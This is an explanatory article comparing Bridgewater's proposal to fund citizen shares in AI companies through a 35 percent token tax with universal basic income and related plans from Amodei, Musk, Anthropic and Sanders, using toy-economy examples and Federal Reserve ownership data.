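# Bridgewater's plan to give citizens shares in AI companies, compared with universal basic income

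## Background: wages, ownership and payments to everyone

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do much of the work that people now do for pay. If it does, more of the income from that work could go to company owners and less to employees. Governments that wanted to share the gains could send everyone regular payments or give everyone a stake in the companies that profit.

Some technology leaders favor universal basic income. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said it could become necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Executives at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates want the government to tax AI usage, buy shares in leading AI companies with the money and give those shares to citizens, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers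 on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026). They published a policy paper on 4 August 2026 and have discussed their ideas informally with policymakers from both parties.

Bridgewater is a hedge fund, a firm that invests for large clients such as pension funds and governments. It describes itself as a "global macro" investor, meaning it bets mainly on the movements of whole economies (interest rates, currencies, stock markets) and less on the fortunes of single companies. Its founder, Ray Dalio, stepped down as chief executive in 2017, gave up control in 2022, and sold his last shares and left the board in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bridgewater Founder Dalio Sells His Remaining Stake in Firm* (2025). Nir Bar Dea is now chief executive. Greg Jensen is managing chief investment officer, and Bridgewater lists Karen Karniol-Tambour and Bob Prince as co-chief investment officers. To improve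 its returns, Bar Dea has shrunk the firm from about $150 billion under management in 2022 to about $102 billion, according to Yang's Chinese-language *Bridgewater's Reforms Show Early Results* (2026). Bar Dea and Jensen wrote the August paper with two colleagues, Danny DeBois and Alexa Rozario. Bridgewater also has a group that uses AI to trade, so the firm would have to pay the tax it recommends.

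### Labor share and capital share

Economists divide a country's income into two parts. The labor share is the part that people receive for working, as wages and benefits. The capital share is the part that goes to the owners of companies, land and other assets.

A hypothetical country of ten people shows why the division between wages and profits matters. All ten work for the same wage, and one of them also owns every company. The country produces 100 units of goods a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to profits. Then AI raises output to 120, while total wages fall to 55.

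| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 120 |
| Wages | 60 | 55 |
| Profits | 40 | 65 |
| Labor share | 60% | 46% |
| Capital share | 40% | 54% |
| Average income per person | 10 | 12 |
| Income of a worker who owns nothing | 6 | 5.5 |
| Income of the worker who owns the companies | 46 | 70.5 |

Average income rises by 20 percent, but nine out of ten people are about 8 percent poorer. The table measures income by the goods it can buy, so this loss already accounts for cheaper goods.

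In this economy, someone who receives a fraction *s* of all profits has an income of 6 + 40*s* before AI and 5.5 + 65*s* after it, so they gain from AI if *s* is above 2 percent. That is a fifth of the 10 percent each person would own if the companies were split equally. But nine of the ten people own nothing, so their incomes fall from 6 to 5.5.

The nine workers together lose 4.5 units and the owner gains 24.5, so the country could easily afford to make up the workers' loss. A tax of about 7 percent on profits, paid out to them in cash, would restore their old incomes. So would giving them about 7 percent of the companies' shares, if the companies paid out all their profits. The two are also equivalent in the real world, up to a point. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) write in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that a government already has an "implicit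 ownership position" in business because it taxes profits. The cash payments and the shares stop being equivalent when profits change, when people sell their shares or when a new government rewrites the tax.

A fall in the labor share does not prove that workers have lost anything, because the share can fall while wages rise. If wages in the toy economy had risen from 60 out of 100 to 66 out of 120, the labor share would have dropped from 60 to 55 percent, but every worker would have been 10 percent better off.

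The toy economy also spreads the loss evenly, and real losses may be much less even. Total wages would fall by the same proportion if one worker in twelve lost their job, which economists call displacement, and the other eleven kept their full pay. An equal payment to everyone, in cash or in shares, would then compensate eleven people for a loss they had not suffered and leave the twelfth with far less than a wage.

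Nobody knows which of these cases AI will produce. Dynan and colleagues, three economists who study the US federal budget, work through four scenarios but decline to assign probabilities to them. In the mildest, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth across most of the private economy. After three decades, the economy is about 16 percent larger than official projections imply, and everyone's income has risen in proportion. Few people would then demand a new system of payments or shares, since they would already receive part of the gains under the existing division of income.

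Their most extreme scenario adds a percentage point a year, cuts the number of workers by 6 percent and sends all the extra income to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. The labor and capital shares then nearly swap sizes. This is the toy economy on a national scale, and the kind of future that both Amodei's and Bridgewater's proposals are meant to insure against.

### Who owns US shares now

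Ownership in the United States is less lopsided than in the toy economy, but still very concentrated. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates that the wealthiest 1 percent of households held $28.3 trillion in company stock and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025 (*Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*). The next 9 percent held $20.9 trillion, according to the matching series for the 90th to 99th percentiles. Together, the top tenth held $49.2 trillion, roughly 87 percent of all the stock and mutual funds households owned.

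The bottom half of households held 1.1 percent of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the first quarter of 2026, the latest figure in the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The 40 percent of households between the bottom half and the top tenth held about 12 percent. With a little over 130 million households in the country, the average holding is around $3.7 million in the top tenth and a little over $9,000 in the bottom half.

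Rising stock prices widen such a gap even if nobody buys or sells anything. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the value of the stock owned by the richest 0.1 percent grew by about $2 trillion, according to Federal Reserve data, which is about three times what the entire bottom half owned. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reported that the top 1 percent's share of all wealth, including homes and savings, reached 31.7 percent in late 2025, mainly because of three years of strong stock markets.

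The Federal Reserve bases these figures on a household survey held every three years and estimates the quarters in between, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, so small changes between quarters mean little. The stock figures include shares in private as well as publicly traded corporations, so a founder's stake in an unlisted AI company counts. They exclude workplace retirement accounts such as 401(k) plans, which the Federal Reserve counts separately. Many middle-income families therefore have more invested in the stock market than the figures suggest. But retirement accounts are also unequally distributed. The households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, fewer than one in a hundred, hold 10.6 percent of the money in them, according to the Federal Reserve's series on defined contribution pensions.

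In the toy economy, a worker needed a fifth of an equal share to come out ahead. The bottom half of American households has about one forty-fifth of an equal share, and the next 40 percent has about three tenths, slightly over the threshold. That threshold cannot show which real families would gain or lose, because it comes from invented numbers and assumes that everyone earns the same wage. The gap between the two groups is real, though. If wages fell and profits rose, the bottom half would have almost nothing to offset the loss, while the next 40 percent would have something.

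Ownership also brings risk. Stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Households that own little stock have missed the gains of the AI boom, but they would also avoid most of the direct losses if it ended badly. A program that gave them shares would expose them to both the gains and the losses.

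### What people would receive

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every adult or resident, regardless of income or work. However, Dynan and colleagues note that many proposals include age limits or reduce the payment as income rises, and that some would replace existing benefits while others would add to them.

Citizen shares are company shares that the state gives to individuals, who own them personally. A public wealth fund is a pool of investments that the state owns on the public's behalf and that may or may not pay out cash. Economists usually call it a sovereign wealth fund, and many countries have one. Brunei's fund owns nearly 20 percent of Bridgewater.

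The border between citizen shares and a public wealth fund is blurry because personal ownership comes in degrees. At one end, in an example from Dynan and colleagues, each person gets shares in an index fund (a fund that holds shares in nearly every listed US company) on reaching adulthood and can sell them at any time, perhaps with a penalty for selling before old age. At the other end, each person gets a claim on a state fund at birth, cannot sell it or borrow against it, and must turn it into a pension later in life. Both arrangements give citizens a balance in an account in their own name, but only the first lets them decide what to do with the money, which means they can also squander it.

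For recipients, a public wealth fund that pays an annual dividend is much like UBI, because they receive cash without having to manage an investment. The main difference is that the amount may depend on how the fund's investments perform.

### Where the money would come from

Bridgewater's proposal relies on a token tax, which is a tax on the use of AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text or data that these models process, often a short word or part of a longer one. Companies that sell access to AI models commonly charge by the million tokens. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes the tax as a surcharge applied at the point of sale, like a sales tax.

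The tax can be a flat charge per token or a percentage of the price, and the two raise different amounts as AI gets cheaper. If a million tokens cost $10, a flat charge of $1 per million tokens and a 10 percent tax both raise $1. If the price then falls to $5, the flat charge still raises $1 per million tokens, but the percentage tax raises 50 cents.

The proceeds of a token tax could be used in different ways. Bridgewater would use them to buy shares for citizens. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* describes a program, funded by a similar tax and government stakes in leading AI companies, that would spend the money on direct payments to Americans, retraining and public oversight of AI. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg proposes that the government start collecting the tax immediately but hold the money until it knows more about what displaced workers need, and then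 decide how to help them.

A government that decided to give people cash could likewise fund it in many ways. Amodei has suggested a tax on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains, the profits people make when they sell assets. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Dynan and colleagues cite, would finance a UBI by taxing consumption.

The public could also gain ownership of AI companies without a token tax or buying shares. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Debatable* that Senator Bernie Sanders has been working on a bill that would charge AI companies a one-time tax of 50 percent, paid in their own stock. This stock levy would put the shares in a public wealth fund, so citizens would not hold them personally. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund, but in the version under discussion with the Trump administration, the companies would donate the shares.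 Industry sources guessed at stakes of 1 to 5 percent, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026).

Public debate tends to merge the question of where the money comes from with the question of how people receive it, so objections to one are mistaken for objections to the other. If companies can avoid a token tax, that is a problem for every plan that relies on one, including plans that pay cash. A government could still buy shares for citizens with income tax revenue. Similarly, someone who thinks poor families need money this month has a reason to prefer cash to shares, but that doesn't settle which tax should fund the payments.

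The choices sometimes constrain each other. The government can send out the dollars from a token tax directly, but if it wants shares, it must buy them at market prices. If it collects shares through a stock levy, it can hand them over or hold them, but to send checks it must sell them or wait for dividends. The government could also borrow to buy stock, which Dynan and colleagues call a "leveraged bet". The public would gain if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt, but taxpayers would owe the difference if they earned less.

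## Bridgewater's case for giving people shares

Bridgewater made its case in an August paper, *Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime*, but the proposal to give people shares made headlines only in October. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, the firm summarizes the paper as a call for immediate action to prevent widespread disruption of society and catastrophic accidents.

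The New York Post reported on the share plan on 5 October. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* and HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* followed a day later. Both articles credit Jensen personally with the argument that shares are better than cash. HedgeCo.Net traces the token tax to the August paper.

Between the paper's publication and the headlines, Jensen and Bar Dea made their case in essays and interviews. Judging by the summaries on Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen* page, they talked mostly about regulation, safety and job losses.

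| Date in 2026 | Publication or event | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Jensen on a quarterly call | The case for regulation; AI companies' need for capital |
| 4 August | Bridgewater's policy paper | The need for immediate policy action |
| 14 August | Bar Dea and Jensen's guest essay in The New York Times | How choices made now affect who benefits from AI |
| 27 August | Jensen and Bar Dea in conversation with their colleague Jim Haskel | Regulation, a possible major safety incident and displacement |
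| 11 September | Interview with Jensen | AI-caused disasters and the rules needed now |
| 17 September | Jensen's Q&A with The Information | The concentration of computing capacity |
| 5 October | New York Post report | The token tax, shares for citizens and talks in Washington |
| 26 October | Bar Dea and Jensen's guest essay in The Economist | A reply to skeptics of AI regulation |

HedgeCo.Net describes the firm's informal talks with policymakers from both parties as lobbying. Politicians on both sides had already shown interest in public stakes in AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters in June that a partnership with the public "would be a beautiful thing". Sanders unveiled his stock levy the same month. But interest in the general idea does not amount to support for Bridgewater's version, and in early October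 HedgeCo.Net was still asking whether anyone in Congress would sponsor it.

### How the plan would work

The plan starts with a 35 percent tax on AI usage, which Bridgewater estimates could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. That could mean $600 billion in 2030 alone or the total raised by then. Raising that much would require customers to spend about $1.7 trillion on AI before tax, either in a single year or over several. The estimate depends on how fast AI sales grow and how many customers find a way around the tax.

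Bridgewater justifies the tax mainly by arguing that work done by AI should not have a tax advantage over work done by people. Suppose a company pays an employee $100 in wages. The company also owes $7.65 in payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and Medicare (the US public pension and health insurance programs for older people), so it spends $107.65 in total. The employee owes another $7.65 in payroll taxes and, say, $12 in income tax, and keeps $80.35.

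If an AI model can do the same work for $100, the company saves money by switching to it, even though the employee takes home $80.35. The company switches because of the tax system. With Bridgewater's 35 percent token tax, the AI would cost $135 and the company would keep the employee. It would switch only if the AI's price before tax fell below about $80, almost exactly what the employee takes home, so in this example the token tax makes the tax system roughly neutral between the two.

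The match may be a coincidence, since it depends on the $12 of income tax. The example also understates how much AI is taxed. AI companies pay tax on their profits and their employees pay income tax, so a neutral rate would be somewhat lower. A token tax would apply equally to AI that replaces nobody, such as a program that helps a nurse write up notes.

The government would then use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies, either from existing shareholders or directly from the companies, which would issue new ones. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and the government spends $100. If it buys ten existing shares, citizens own 10 percent of the company and the sellers get the $100. If it buys ten new shares, citizens own about 9 percent and the company has another $100 to spend on chips and data centers. Citizens' shares are worth $100 in both cases, but buying new shares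 also finances the AI industry.

AI companies could use the money. In February, Jensen's *How We're Processing AI's More Dangerous Phase* forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would invest a combined $650 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. In July, Jensen (2026) warned in *A Critical Time for AI* that the companies developing the most advanced models were about to run short of capital. If the federal government spent $600 billion on new shares, it would ease that shortage. According to HedgeCo.Net, critics have asked whether the purchases would amount to further public support for the industry. That concern is much stronger for new shares than for existing ones, though a large and predictable buyer would tend to push up the price of both.

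Finally, the government would distribute the shares to citizens. Neither Hedgeweek nor HedgeCo.Net reports who would qualify, whether the shares would carry votes or whether people could sell them. If people could sell immediately, the plan would work much like a cash payment for anyone who wanted cash. Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* describes a related plan from a brainstorming session with technology executives. Every adult who votes would get an account invested across the stock market and would have to leave the money there for at least 20 years. That would give the investment time to grow, but someone who lost their job in the third year couldn't use it to pay the rent.

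Bridgewater also suggests using revenue from the tax to reduce taxes on workers and to support people who lose their jobs to automation. Hedgeweek and HedgeCo.Net report these ideas alongside the share plan, but not how Bridgewater would rank them or divide the money. All three would draw on the same revenue. The $600 billion is roughly a third of what federal payroll taxes raise in a year, so a tax cut large enough for workers to notice would use up much of the money for shares. A payroll tax cut would also narrow the gap between taxes on people and taxes on AI, so a token tax well below 35 percent could close the rest.

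Other supporters of a token tax would spend the money on jobs and public services instead of shares or cash. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a bill that would put the revenue into housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care as automation spreads. This spending would create jobs for displaced workers and provide housing and care for everyone else. The argument that AI should not have a tax advantage supports that bill as much as it supports Bridgewater's plan, so the case for shares needs separate arguments.

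### Why shares instead of a basic income

Jensen argues that shares would let people participate in the economy more fully than government cash would, and would give politicians less control over how and when people benefit, according to Hedgeweek.

The participation argument is strongest in the toy economy, where AI cut each worker's wage from 6 units to 5.5. The companies pay out all their profits, so either 0.5 units of cash a year or a 0.77 percent share of the companies would make up the loss. The table shows how each would hold up if the economy changed again.

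| What happens next | Worker's income with a fixed cash payment | Worker's income with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes (wage 5.5, profits 65) | 6 | 6 |
| AI takes over more work (wage 5, profits 130) | 5.5 | 6 |
| The AI boom fades (wage 5.5, profits 32.5) | 6 | 5.75 |

The shares act as insurance against AI. If AI takes over more work, wages fall and profits rise, so the shares pay more when workers need the money. With a fixed cash payment, workers would have to wait for politicians to raise it. If the boom fades, the shares do worse, but workers have kept their wages and need less help.

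A government could get the same result with cash by using a profits tax to send each person 0.77 percent of all profits. The payments would then rise and fall exactly as dividends do. So the participation argument works against a UBI that pays a fixed amount, but not against one that pays a fixed percentage of profits.

The insurance also depends on owning shares in the right companies. In July, Jensen said that regulation, slow adoption and competition from cheaper models all threatened the revenue growth of leading AI developers. If most businesses choose cheaper models, AI could still replace many workers while the companies that developed it earn very little. The gains would go to businesses that use AI, or to their customers through lower prices. Citizens with shares in the leading AI companies would lose wages and gain almost nothing in return. Shares in the whole stock market would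 protect them better, because they would include many businesses that use AI.

Another difficulty is that the government would buy at market prices, which already reflect the growth investors expect. Citizens would earn the ordinary return for taking the risk, and more only if AI companies outperformed expectations. They could also do much worse. In Bridgewater's *Is an AI Bubble Ahead of Us or Behind Us* (2024), Jensen argued that an AI bubble was still to come. If he was right, a government that started buying in the next few years might pay bubble prices. Spreading the purchases over many years would reduce that risk.

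Jensen's argument about politicians doesn't depend on prices. A UBI is set by law, so the people who rely on it depend on the government. It can raise the payment before an election and let inflation erode it afterwards, or attach conditions to the money. Once people own shares, company directors decide on the dividends and the owners decide when to sell, if the rules let them. The argument also distinguishes Jensen's plan from a public wealth fund such as the one in Sanders' bill, which seven commissioners nominated by the president would oversee, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

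Politicians would still have a lot of control before people received their shares. Congress would set the tax rate, decide which companies count as "leading" and choose who qualifies. It could also end the program at any time, and people would then keep the shares they had but receive no more. Jensen's claim is therefore stronger for shares people already own than for those they have yet to receive. Historical evidence is needed to show whether governments find it harder to take away property than payments.

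Jensen and Bar Dea also argue for acting quickly. According to Hedgeweek, they warn that AI's disruptive effects will be considerably harder to deal with once businesses and society depend on the technology. This is a plausible reason to introduce the tax soon, because a company that has replaced its customer service department with AI will fight a 35 percent tax harder than one still running a trial. It is a less convincing reason to buy shares soon. Buying early is cheaper only if investors are underestimating AI, and Weinberg's proposal to collect the tax now and choose how to spend it later would also address the concern about delay.

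### How many workers AI might displace

Bar Dea has put the labor dislocation from AI at 18 percent. The United States has about 160 million workers, so that would be about 29 million people. It is unclear what period his estimate covers or how he arrived at it.

Spread over ten years, that would be about 240,000 people a month. US employers already lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a typical month, so layoffs would rise by about a seventh. If the same job losses happened over two years, layoffs would rise by 1.2 million a month, or about 70 percent.

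How long people stay out of work matters just as much, and "dislocation" could describe either a few months without a job or never working again. If 29 million people lost their jobs over ten years and each found another within six months, about 1.4 million of them would be out of work at any one time, or slightly under 1 percent of all workers. If none of them ever worked again, all 29 million would be out of work by the end of the decade.

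Other estimates are lower, but not by an order of magnitude. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who has long doubted that AI will raise productivity much, thinks 10 percent of jobs will likely be displaced within the next decade, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. That would affect about 16 million people. In the most extreme scenario from Dynan and colleagues, 6 percent fewer people work, but they count only the lasting decline. If 18 percent of workers lost their jobs and two thirds of them found new ones, the lasting decline would also be 6 percent. Bar Dea's figure may therefore be less of an outlier than it first appears.

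A high figure strengthens the case for doing something about displacement, but it is a weak argument for giving everyone the same number of shares. $600 billion comes to about $2,200 each if divided among the roughly 270 million adults in the United States, or about $21,000 each if divided among 29 million displaced workers. Shares worth $2,200 would make up for little of a lost salary, and the dividends on them would be smaller. If Bar Dea is right about the scale of the problem, Bridgewater's suggestion of using the revenue to support displaced workers looks more urgent than its plan for shares.

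One reply is that governments may find it hard to tell who lost a job because of AI, especially when companies simply stop hiring, and giving everyone shares avoids that problem. Another is that the shares are meant to accumulate. Someone who received $2,200 in shares every year for 20 years would have $44,000 before any growth. But that requires the government to raise $600 billion every year, and it helps people displaced in the 2040s far more than those displaced in the 2020s.

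### Supervising the largest AI companies

The share plan is one part of a larger program. Jensen has suggested closer supervision for any company that controls more than about 5 percent of US or global AI computing capacity, according to Hedgeweek. He compares this to how regulators treat systemically important banks, those so large that the failure of one could bring down others. Regulators watch these banks more closely and require them to hold larger financial reserves. He has also warned that a few companies could gain control of a large part of the world's computing capacity within the next few years.

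Bridgewater also wants government officials to regularly interview employees of AI companies about the risks of new models and what the companies are doing about them. Employees often learn about problems long before the public does, and routine interviews would let them raise concerns without becoming whistleblowers.

These proposals are in tension with the share plan. The companies with the most computing capacity are likely to be among those whose shares the government would buy. If strict supervision lowered their profits, every citizen's shares would lose value, and citizens would complain to politicians. Broad ownership could therefore make voters more tolerant of AI companies just when Bridgewater wants the government to be tougher on them. The conflict would be milder if citizens owned shares in the whole stock market, because AI companies would be a smaller part of their holdings.

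Shares also might not reduce the concentration of power that worries Jensen. Even if the shares carried votes, millions of people with tiny stakes would have little reason to study a company's affairs, so executives would be as free as before. The plan would spread AI companies' profits more widely, but supervision would have to be the main limit on their power.

### Bridgewater's own interests

Critics can point out that Bridgewater and its executives stand to gain from AI. Jensen was an early backer of OpenAI and Anthropic. The firm invests in the sector, and it says it set up its AI trading group, AIA Labs, in 2023 to build "a wholly artificial investor that can outcompete humans". HedgeCo.Net reported that observers had told the New York Post the firm's investments could benefit if AI spread more smoothly and with less opposition.

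Bridgewater replies that the taxes and regulations it recommends would apply to the firm too. This is true, but it answers only part of the charge. Suppose an investment firm spends $100 million a year on AI and owns $5 billion of AI stocks. A 35 percent token tax would cost it $35 million a year. If government purchases raised the value of its stocks by just 0.7 percent, the firm would make back the first year's tax. These numbers are invented, and Bridgewater's could be quite different, but paying the tax doesn't prove that a firm would lose from the plan as a whole.

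It is also hard to tell which policies would benefit Bridgewater. A token tax would reduce demand for AI and hurt AI companies and their early backers, while government purchases would help them. Supervision of the largest companies could burden OpenAI and Anthropic, or it could protect them by discouraging rivals from growing. A hedge fund can bet against stocks as well as buy them, and Bridgewater warns readers of its research that its positions often differ from its published conclusions. Jensen may also simply believe what he says. He has charitable interests in the safe development of AI and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time.

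Fear of a worse policy may be a more plausible motive than profit from the plan. In an earlier client note, Bridgewater predicted that a populist backlash could lead to much more aggressive regulation of AI, and that AI could become a central issue in the 2028 election. Amodei has openly made a similar argument to other wealthy people. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that he wrote in January that if billionaires don't support a good tax on AI wealth, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". An investor with a large stake in AI might gladly accept a 35 percent token tax to avoid a 50 percent stock levy.

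Bridgewater's self-interest doesn't make the plan bad for the public, because the firm and the public could both benefit if wide ownership of AI companies prevented a destructive backlash. The strength of the arguments about growth and political control doesn't depend on who makes them.

The charge is more useful as a guide to what needs checking. The $600 billion estimate and the 18 percent figure both come from Bridgewater, and both make the plan look more attractive or more urgent, so they need support from people with less at stake. The decision to buy shares at market prices needs the same scrutiny because it is the part of the plan most favorable to existing shareholders. A stock levy would take shares from them without payment, whereas Bridgewater's plan would pay them the full price for any shares they sold. Customers would end up paying for those purchases if AI companies passed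 the token tax on to them.

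## The case for regular cash payments

Jensen's doubts about government cash put him at odds with several of the best-known people in technology. Some supported cash payments before AI became the main argument for them. In 2017, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told Harvard graduates that society should explore UBI to give everyone "a cushion to try new ideas". Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, later gave $3 million to cash programs in US cities to help narrow gaps in wealth and income, according to Rajan's *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (2026).

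More recent supporters usually cite job losses. The investor Vinod Khosla wants a UBI so that people can live well as jobs disappear, but warns that AI's abundance will reach them only if politics allows it, as Lichtenberg reports in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman has moved from supporting cash toward supporting ownership, according to Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026). Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, have explained their support for cash at the greatest length, but they disagree about when the payments should start and who should fund them.

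### Amodei's conditions

Amodei (2026) published his proposal in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay about how slowly governments react to AI. He warns that AI can go from a toy to a world-changing technology in the years it takes Congress to pass a law. He expects it to bring both very fast growth and very high inequality. Governments have traditionally worried that redistribution would slow growth, but in the economy Amodei describes, growth comes easily and the main difficulty is sharing it.

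Amodei would turn to cash payments last. He would first collect better data on job displacement, then pay to slow it down. One way to do that is wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paying job. If a translator earning $70,000 lost that job and found another at $50,000, full wage insurance would pay $20,000 a year. The translator would then have a reason to take the new job instead of holding out for the old salary. Amodei would also offer tax incentives to employers who avoid layoffs. He concedes that these policies can be inefficient, but thinks AI's productivity gains would probably cover the cost.

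He would turn to long-term income support, such as a UBI, only after a large and permanent fall in the demand for labor. Even then, he writes of supporting "a significant fraction of the labor force" rather than everyone. He also mentions universal capital accounts (investment accounts for all citizens) as another way to provide this support.

Both taxes Amodei suggests have gaps. He doesn't define the "relevant companies" he would tax. A tax on AI developers alone would miss the businesses that save money by using AI, while a broader one would also apply to companies that haven't replaced any workers. A higher capital gains tax would miss founders who never sell, even if their shares gain billions of dollars in value.

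### Musk's "universal high income"

Musk promises larger payments with less explanation. In a post on 17 April, he called federal checks that provide a "universal HIGH INCOME" the best response to unemployment caused by AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Widerquist (2026), a philosopher who has long argued for basic income, replies in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* that this is a UBI with a new name. He points out that "basic" can mean a base beneath people's other income, however high that base is.

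In June, after Vice President JD Vance had confirmed the government's interest in acquiring stakes in leading AI companies, Musk said it would be better to send people money from the Treasury, according to BB.LV's *Elon Musk Proposed Giving Money to People* (2026). The companies under discussion included xAI, which Musk founded, so he has a financial reason to prefer cash payments.

Musk has not specified an amount, eligibility rules or a timetable, as Barrington notes in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (2026), but he has said where the money would come from. When asked in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) whether higher taxes on capital should fund a universal income, he answered that the Treasury should simply issue checks using newly created money. He defines inflation as the ratio of money to goods and services, so prices would still fall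 as long as output grew faster than the money supply.

If an economy has $100 and 100 goods, each costs about $1. If robots raise output to 1,100 goods, the government can create another $400 and the average price still falls to about 45 cents, as long as people keep spending money at the same speed.

At ordinary growth rates, this method would fund only a small payment. The US money supply, counting cash and most bank deposits, is roughly $23 trillion. If output grew by 3 percent a year, the government could create about $690 billion a year without raising prices, or around $2,600 per adult. To pay every adult $12,000 a year this way, output would have to grow by about 14 percent a year. These figures are optimistic, because banks normally create much of the new money when they lend.

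The most extreme scenario from Dynan and colleagues adds only one percentage point to annual productivity growth, far too little for Musk's plan to work. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the economy grows by 50 percent in 2032, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, though critics dispute the scenario's assumptions. Musk's plan could work with growth that fast, but it offers nothing to people who lose their jobs before the boom arrives.

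Musk's checks would also have a hidden cost for people who hold a lot of cash. If the government created no money, falling prices would benefit everyone in proportion to the cash they held. By creating money and dividing it equally, the government would take that gain from people with large bank balances and share it among everyone. People who keep their wealth in shares would lose very little, whereas Amodei would ask owners to pay for the cash.

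Widerquist thinks Musk's inflation forecast is possible but naive as a basis for payments that must continue every year. He expects governments would at some point need to restrain spending by wealthier people, and that well-targeted taxes would be the best way to do it. When an interviewer from The Economist asked Musk whether he should pay more tax to fund transfers, Musk replied that he already pays a great deal, expects to pay trillions of dollars more, and thinks taxation will matter less as money becomes less important.

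### Anthropic's three stages

Anthropic released its own policy framework alongside Amodei's essay. The framework ties each response to the unemployment rate and includes UBI only in the last of three stages. Anthropic also committed $200 million, but Fortune (2026) found few details about that money.

| Unemployment | Main response | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American | Wage insurance, tax credits for retaining workers, training grants |
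| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, extended automatically | Help for hard-hit industries; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly including UBI | New taxes; more public spending on care, education and similar work |

The accounts in the first stage would build on those the federal government already opens for children at birth. Anthropic (2026) would extend them to young adults and to workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. People could withdraw money to retrain or move, and the accounts could hold shares in AI companies. The company admits that the accounts would do little for people who lose their jobs soon, because investments take years to grow, which is also why it wants to start early.

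The monthly payments in the second stage look like a basic income but come with conditions. They would go to displaced workers who have exhausted their unemployment insurance, and to new workers who can show they have searched for a job without success. People who take jobs in fields with shortages, such as health care, would receive more. At this level of unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules that slow displacement, provided the rules apply to every company.

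In the third stage, benefits would gradually stop depending on what people used to earn. Unemployment insurance normally replaces part of a lost wage, so a former lawyer gets more than a former cashier. That difference is easier to defend for six months than for six years, and Anthropic would move both workers toward the same minimum payment. The system would then be close to a UBI. But the company says it is not ready to advocate specific policies for this stage, and lists UBI as one candidate alongside public wealth funds, ownership stakes for workers and much larger investment accounts.

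The company whose chief executive is among the most prominent supporters of cash wants to give people investments now and may want to give them cash later. Bridgewater would use some of its token tax to support displaced workers. Both want people to have some ownership and some cash. They disagree mainly about which should come first and how bad things must get before the other is needed.

Using unemployment as the trigger could delay the cash further. The official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose 95 people have jobs and five are looking. If ten workers lose their jobs and give up searching, the rate rises only from 5 percent to 5.6 percent, even though more than a tenth of the jobs have gone. Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that studies the economics of AI, suggests watching hiring and workforce participation instead. Anthropic also recommends tracking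 participation, wages and labor's share of income, but its stages still include unemployment figures.

Widerquist objects that half a century of automation has left unemployment no higher than in the 1960s, so a program that begins only after mass unemployment might never begin. He notes that most of the gains from automation have gone to people at the top. For him, the problems are low pay and insecurity, and they justify a UBI today.

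### Why basic-income advocates prefer cash

Advocates argue that a UBI solves practical problems because it is regular, comes in cash and has no conditions.

People can use regular cash payments to pay rent and other bills as they come due, which they can't do with shares they aren't able to sell. Even people who are allowed to sell may have to do so when prices are low. AI share prices could fall in the same month that a worker is laid off, and a family without savings can't wait for them to recover. A fixed payment carries no market risk, although inflation can reduce its value.

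Cash payments are also simple for recipients, who don't need to understand dividends, decide when to sell shares or pay for advice. The government doesn't have to check how many job applications they have sent or demand the money back when they find work. It does need an accurate list of residents and a way to reach people without bank accounts, but a share program would need those too, along with millions of investment accounts.

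Advocates also argue that businesses need customers. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, Mureithi (2026) cites the futurist Martin Ford's argument that if jobs stop giving consumers money, something else must. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, Santens (2026) uses a paper by the economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas to explain why companies won't solve this problem themselves.

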